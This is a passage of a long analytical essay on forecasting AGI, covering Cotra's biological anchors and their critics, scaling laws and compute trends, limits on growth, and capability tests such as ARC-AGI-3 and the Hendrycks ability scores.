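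Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, because she didn't trust any single one. The lifetime anchor is a version of the sum above, but she set it at about 10²⁸, ten thousand times higher. She did this partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all the nervous systems that ever existed, on the theory that evolution was a huge search that eventually produced the human brain. She assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the processing power of a tiny worm.

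The genome anchor starts from the brain's processing speed but assumes the model has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes that training resembles evolution, where useful feedback is rare, so the model needs a huge amount of experience.

Cotra gave most of the weight to three further anchors, which assume an ordinary neural network with about the brain's processing speed. They differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This takes about a second for a model guessing the next word, but could take years for one running a company, and each training step would then require far more computation.

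| Anchor | Typical total (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was much too low. The highest total is ten trillion times the lowest, and she chose the weights using her own judgement.

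Cotra then estimated when this much computation would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, that better methods would halve the operations needed every two or three years, and that spending would grow until one training run cost 1% of the largest country's GDP. In her model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

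By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast from that date to about 2040, largely because she had come to think that AI able to do most AI research would be transformative enough. In February 2026, according to a summary of her interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, she expected systems better than the best human experts at any remote computer task to arrive in the early 2030s. Weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her January forecasts for software much too conservative.

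The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the middle one barely changes the estimates. Cotra did fairly well on spending and chip prices. Her main mistake was expecting methods to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was closer to 200%. She had based the 30% figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had acknowledged spending less time on it than on any other part of the model.

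Errors of this kind compound. Alexander compares an expected 3.6-fold yearly improvement in effective computing (operations adjusted for how well developers use them) with an actual one of 10.7-fold, a gap that grows to more than 200-fold after five years. The analyst John Crox put the newer growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

### Does the comparison fix a date at all?

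Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, thought this approach was worthless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988. He argues that brains and computers use their operations so differently that matching the brain's number of operations doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. He notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so by the same logic we should get AGI as soon as we can supply a computer with 20 watts. That is obviously wrong because a brain and a laptop do very different things with a watt, and Yudkowsky thinks they do equally different things with an operation.

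He also thought 2050 was too late an estimate. If the methods of 2020 would take until the 2050s to succeed, he expected someone to find a better method first.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific complaints but defended the method as a way to limit the range of sensible dates. He argued that training one gigantic model is a crude way to build AI, and that if crude methods would work by a certain date, cleverer ones should work sooner. That date is therefore a rough upper limit.

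This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. An upper limit of 2050 is compatible with AGI arriving next year, so it can't reassure anyone. It also holds only if the crude method would work, which Marcus and LeCun deny. Even the evolution anchor, the most generous of the six, may be too low to serve as an upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that repeating evolution would also mean simulating the environment in which animals evolved, which could take far more computing resources than storing text or running a simple video game.

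Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his reasons for it. Hardly anyone who expects present methods to succeed still thinks they'll take until the 2050s. But Alexander's review found no sign, as of early 2026, of the new kind of method Yudkowsky had expected. Progress had come mostly from more computing power and steady refinements, much as Cotra had assumed.

### If the lifetime figure is already behind us

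Training PaLM took more than 10²⁴ operations, but its abilities were far below those of a 30-year-old adult. One explanation is that the estimate of the brain's processing power is too low. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations per second, a lifetime comes to 10³⁰ operations, and today's developers are still short by a factor of 10,000. Neuroscientists can't rule this out, though Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones.

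If his range is about right, processing power alone isn't enough, and the difference must lie in how the brain uses its operations and what it learns from. The lifetime sum also leaves out evolution, which gave every newborn a brain already good at learning. Moravec noted that the genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the brain's 100 trillion synapses one by one. So evolution probably supplied a method of learning more than a finished set of knowledge, and developers may be able to find a comparable method without repeating evolution's whole search.

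People learn from much less language than large language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 130 million by age 18. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

However, children also see, hear and touch things all day. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated this sensory input at about a million bits per second, or 10¹⁵ bits over 30 years. At 20 bits per token, Llama 3's training text is about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this very rough count a person takes in more raw data than Llama 3 was trained on. Much of the sensory data is repetitive, though, and the commenter also cites Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two and still mastered language. Sight and sound may explain part of the human advantage, but probably not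 all of it.

The brain also uses little energy. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, but it draws up to 700 watts, or 35 times as much power as a brain. Over 30 years, a brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at full speed would use about 19 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling, or about 3,500 times as much.

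But developers pay for that training only once. Every person has to learn to read from scratch, whereas each copy of a program, as Moravec put it, is "born" fully educated. A company that can run a million copies of one model can spread the cost of very inefficient training across all of them. Poor efficiency therefore doesn't prove that present methods will fail, provided that more operations keep producing more ability.

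## What scaling measurements show about processing power

The best-known argument that more computation keeps producing more ability is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of training by reward. Sutton wrote that the big lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". The lesson is bitter for researchers who spend years building their own knowledge of chess or grammar into a program, because a simpler program with far more computing power later beats it. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computing keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers.

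The essay is about which methods work best. It doesn't show how much ability a given amount of compute produces, which we need to know to judge how near AGI is.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's error from the size of the run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that language models' prediction error fell smoothly as they increased the size of the model, the amount of text and the compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

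L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^a is the error added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the error added by the limited amount of text. From their training runs, the researchers estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

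A second formula gives the compute, C, in operations:

C = 6ND

For each token, the computer does about two operations per adjustable number to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to change that number.

If a developer uses 100 times as much compute to make both the model and the text ten times as large, the first penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the second by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The reducible error, meaning everything above E, falls to about half. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its loss is 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With 100 times the compute, the reducible part would be 0.12 and the loss 1.81. Halving the reducible part again would take another hundredfold increase in compute.

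So the returns diminish steeply, but they do so predictably, which is why developers were willing to spend so much on the next run.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues favoured splitting it evenly between model size and training text. Hoffmann's group tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but trained on nearly five times as much text. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on most benchmarks.

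### From prediction error to ability

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. A model that learns to do long division may predict only a few tokens in a million better, so the average hardly moves. Test scores also depend on things that loss leaves out. On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability rose even more.

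To compare loss with ability, researchers need a measure of ability that works over many years. Single benchmarks don't, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that

score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

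where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and s sets how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then finds the numbers that best fit all the scores at once. Because many models share some benchmarks, this puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method, and Anthropic keeps its own version. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, allows a comparison of Anthropic's capability scores for OpenAI's models with the losses that OpenAI measured on a set of its own code.

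| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on capability. OpenAI measured loss after pretraining but before reward training, which made similar models very different. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reward training.

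A given fall in loss also doesn't always come with the same gain in ability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The capability index didn't speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心.

Still, loss is worth tracking. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI techniques merely harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He published the losses of the company's models partly to make this point, even though this gave up some secrecy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the figures as good evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled. I think that's right if "stalled" means that models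 have stopped getting better at prediction. But Chollet's complaint was that pretraining had stopped improving generalization, and a model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code without getting better at unfamiliar problems.

### Where the gains came from

Training compute is the easiest source of progress to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, with a range of fourfold to sixfold, and has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

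Most of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending, although Sutton attributed such growth to cheaper computing. The cost of training a leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed rate. On a logarithmic scale, which suits rates that multiply, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

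Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, is harder to measure. Researchers compare the compute that went into equally capable models from different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, so a model that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next.

That figure is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, and Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast put the gain at about threefold. Ho and colleagues' method treats capability as a single number, though they admit it isn't one. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute would carry over into the efficiency figure.

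If compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold each year, developers get the equivalent of 30 times as much compute annually. The hundredfold increase that halves the reducible error then takes about 16 months, compared with almost three years from compute growth alone. Efficiency would account for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Its share would be about 40% if efficiency grew threefold a year, and about 60% with the rumoured tenfold gain.

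Dividing the credit this way assumes that the two sources are independent, and they aren't, because some methods pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers:

1. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.
2. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient.
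3. The company then tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations. The old methods could match that result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain is only 2.5-fold.

The rest of the apparent gain in efficiency came from the larger run. Most measures also count gains from better data as improvements in efficiency, such as when a company removes junk from its training text and the model learns more from each operation.

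Reward training has made a large difference since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a similar jump. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

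Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the operations a model performs each time it answers. Developers increased reward training and inference compute together, so the index can't show how much each contributed. A company pays for training once but pays for inference with every answer. If most of the gains came from letting models think for longer, each further gain would make every answer more expensive, and progress would slow when customers refused to pay.

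Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against the worry that recent AI progress depends on unsustainable growth in inference spending. One reader suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. If they do, the cost per hour of task is rising.

### Why better methods still need compute

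Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) reported the losses of Anthropic's models since 2023. He wrote that recent capability growth had come mainly from algorithmic progress, so a model's total training compute was a much worse guide to its ability than its loss. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote at about the same time that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

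backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reward training. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter there guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known training run. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index. The seven Claude models on the index from February to July 2026 all scored at least 152, and most of them probably used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for identifying frontier models, and many of the best models may now fall below it.

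Although this seems to count against the bitter lesson, it is consistent with Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better methods also takes compute. The 10²⁶ figure covers the training of one model. To find the methods behind it, researchers train many smaller models, changing one thing at a time and discarding most of the results. The final model's total excludes the compute used for these experiments, including those on methods that never worked.

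Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that each input limits the other: researchers who lack compute can't test their ideas, and extra chips are useless if nobody has a good experiment to run on them. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

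Here "compute" means research compute, and labour can be human or artificial. Doubling compute alone makes progress about 37% faster (2^0.45), and doubling labour alone makes it about 46% faster. Ten times as much labour with the same compute gives about 3.5 times the speed. The exponents are rough assumptions, but in any formula where each input needs the other, increasing only one gives less than proportional gains. These figures don't show how much of the labour AI now supplies.

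Other evidence also points to better methods. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

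So Sutton may still be right, if much of the benefit of compute comes through the search for better methods. But if we credit every clever idea to compute, nothing could count against the bitter lesson. A fair test would compare developers who have similar researchers but very different numbers of chips, to see which of them find better methods.

Outsiders can't currently run even a much simpler test. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI progress from public data but ended up auditing the data. He wanted to relate each system's training compute to its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the system completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems in his sample, which ends in August 2026, have both numbers.

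All 35 systems with downloadable weights have a training compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and none of those eight systems is from 2026.

Costa warns against reading the line through the seven points as the effect of compute. The later systems also had better methods, different data, and more compute available for each answer. More points of the same kind wouldn't separate these effects. Researchers would need controlled sets of models in which only the compute varies. Some small academic sets exist, but developers don't release such sets of frontier models. Given McCandlish's remark about overestimates, some of the existing numbers may also be wrong.

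### Limits on further growth

Growth of fivefold a year can't go on indefinitely, partly because the supply of chips is limited. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A developer can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. But if a developer that buys a tenth of the world's new AI chips increased its purchases fivefold a year, its share would double every year, and in a little over three years it would need every chip made. Epoch AI likewise says that once the top laboratories together hold most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

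Training runs can still get much larger. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran at 40% of full speed for three months, it would do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But if training runs grow fivefold a year, they will use up that tenfold margin in less than a year and a half. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have about two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

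Power makes such sites slow to build. The largest now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and a new one of that size takes about two years. Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs lengthen about 1.4-fold a year and will reach nine months by around 2027. Beyond nine months, it usually makes more sense to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, compute growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

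Money may run short sooner than electricity. According to a projection on Longterm Wiki, the most expensive training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a $1 billion run becomes a $43 billion run after three years and a $525 billion run after five. AI companies and their suppliers already invest close to $1 trillion a year in total. Investors might pay for the $43 billion run if the products earn enough, but it's hard to see who would pay for the $525 billion run.

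The supply of text is limited too. The same wiki cites Epoch's estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, which developers will exhaust sometime between 2026 and 2032. This supply is only 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between larger models and more text, they will need about 2.2 times as much text each year (the square root of five) and run out around early 2028. They can delay this by reusing text or having models write more. Reward training also needs tasks with checkable answers more than it needs new text.

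Epoch AI nevertheless expects present trends to continue through 2030. For that to happen, chip production would have to speed up or the largest developers would have to take a much larger share of the chips. If growth slows, better methods could make up part of the difference, but developers would find them more slowly because their experiments need the same chips.

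## Tests of human-like abilities and of unfamiliar problems

Compute and loss are poor predictors of whether a model can remember what someone told it last week or work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Researchers have tested such abilities directly in two ways. Some adapt psychological tests for people and use them to profile many abilities. Others put a system in a setting it has never seen and measure how quickly it learns.

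### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Its scoring is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of testing people. Psychologists built the theory by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together and grouping them into broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing. The paper uses ten of these abilities, assigns each 10 points, and counts a total of 100 as AGI.

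Many of the tasks are easy for people. One question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. One working-memory task is to watch a film and answer basic questions about it. For long-term memory storage, a system might have to recall the gist of a story, or keep following a user's correction without a reminder.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
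| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, ten of them for images and sound, on which GPT-4 had scored nothing. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* also attributes part of the gain to better mathematics and a much larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories.

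These scores are now old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Models have become much better at reasoning since those tests, so a new test would probably give a higher total. It is harder to guess whether storage would still get a zero, because that may depend on whether the evaluators count written notes as memory.

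The theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, which is a strength. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a developer can't pass by picking the subjects its system is good at. The equal weights are harder to defend. Speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer quickly, counts as much as reasoning, and it seems odd to call a system less intelligent because it is slow with a mouse.

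### What an average hides

A system could score a total of 57 by being mediocre at everything, or by being very good at some things and very bad at others. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a plain average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, whereas a general intelligence should have no serious gaps.

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. There are several ways to average these scores:

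- The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root: (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10), or about 72.
- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals: 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50.

In the harmonic mean of nine scores of 90 and one of 10, the 10 adds as much to the sum of reciprocals as the nine 90s together, so one bad score lowers the mean sharply.

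All three are cases of one formula. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

M is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati didn't want to choose one value of p, so he averaged M over every p from −1 to 1. The system in the example scores about 70, while GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24.

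GPT-5's low score comes largely from its zero for storage. If any of the ten scores is zero, the geometric and harmonic means are also zero. Fourati therefore replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, which gave GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8, so the 16 isn't a reliable measure of GPT-5's abilities.

Fourati also imagined a successor that scores 30 on storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55. Because the coherence score depends so heavily on storage, it is only as reliable as the storage test.

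Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's puzzle sets, which is closer to 24 than to the plain average. This is weak support, since the percentages come from unrelated scales. A year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the same puzzles, which would not justify concluding that its abilities are 95.8% coherent.

The objection is sound, but no single formula suits every case. Strengths sometimes make up for weaknesses, as when a system with a poor memory can search its notes very quickly. But being good at algebra won't help a system describe a photograph it can't see. For most purposes, the ten separate scores are more useful than any average of them.

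### DeepMind's protocol and its easy exam

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind avoid the problem by reporting a separate result for each of their ten faculties. For a fair comparison, the sample of adults must get the same instructions and access to tools as the system. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and evaluators should keep them private so that no system can train on them. An independent group should check the tasks and the results.

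So far this is mostly a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. According to a post by Burnell and colleagues on Google's blog, DeepMind announced a contest in March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes, to fill the gaps in the available tests. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

DeepMind does have measurements from a related test, a benchmark released in November in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Three of the framework's researchers also worked on it. The benchmark checks whether a system gets easy questions right every time, which most benchmarks don't check, but it isn't a run of the protocol.

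The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model passes a family only if it answers all the variants correctly in repeated attempts.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they got at least one right answer in every family, but they passed only 85.8% of the families on average under the strict rule. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers came from visual errors. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common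 were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

Kelly and colleagues chose the original questions partly because it is surprising when a leading model fails them. The exam therefore tests known weaknesses, and the same models may do much better on the questions people actually ask. Tired people also miscount objects, but a model that sometimes can't count four mugs has a weakness that its results in mathematics would not have revealed.

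### Games without instructions

Testing many abilities can fail to measure what Chollet considers central to intelligence, learning something new from little experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point about the Hendrycks scores, which cover many areas but don't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions.

Chollet's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of static puzzles. A system sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and cost $0.20 a puzzle.

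ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must press buttons to find out what they do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that systems can't memorise the answers.

ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. This is a slightly tougher standard than the typical person's performance, because it excludes players who gave up.

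A system's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it uses. Suppose the median player completes a level in 40 actions and a program does it in 4,000 by trying almost everything. The program needed a hundred times as much experience as the player. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so the number of actions measures how much a system learns from each one, not how much computation it uses.

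When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would mean real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context.

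By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%: Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%), Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and GPT-6.2 (100%). The list doesn't include the harness used for these scores. Its 99.95% figure for GPT-6 matches the run with OpenAI's context management, not the standard run, so the November scores probably also come from harnesses that use the developers' own features.

### One model, two scores

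With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

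| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
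| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 96.7% with no extra reasoning when it could keep its earlier work, but only 62.7% with the most reasoning when it couldn't. The runs with the most reasoning were the cheapest, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. But the people in the baseline could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier, while a model using the standard harness has something more like a notepad and a memory that lasts one turn. The 99.9% is therefore arguably the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people.

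A harness can also give a system an advantage that people didn't have. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software. Burnell and colleagues note that if we count the harness as part of the system, then by the same reasoning a person seems to become more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because that is what people will use.

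### Better than the median player, at a price

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Instead, leading models tend either to get a game's mechanics wrong or, once they work them out, to play about as efficiently as a person.

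People are still far cheaper than AI systems. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that pays for the players' time. The energy a brain uses in a session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In these games, Astra has met that standard of efficiency when measured by the number of actions it takes, but not by the energy it uses. The count of actions also leaves out Astra's training, which may have included a great many games.

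ARC Prize called Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which isn't true of managing a shop. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the games measure one part of intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

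ARC Prize's caution is reasonable, but so was Chollet's March prediction. He said in advance what would count as progress, and it happened within six months.

### Astra against the other proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared its results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. For Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine must converse like a person, the Society cited evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. It did the same for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. It found no direct evaluation of Astra on several other dimensions of general intelligence.

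| Proposed test | What a machine must do | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse like a person | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't explain | Evidence from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out unfamiliar games | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Hendrycks score | Reach 100 points across ten abilities | GPT-5: 57 |
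| DeepMind profile | Match the median adult on ten faculties | Tests for several faculties were missing in March 2026 |
| Marcus-Brundage | Succeed at eight of ten tasks | None achieved by September 2026, as far as Marcus knew |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Astra can't take it without a robot |

OpenAI's own results for Astra are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can operate a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench.

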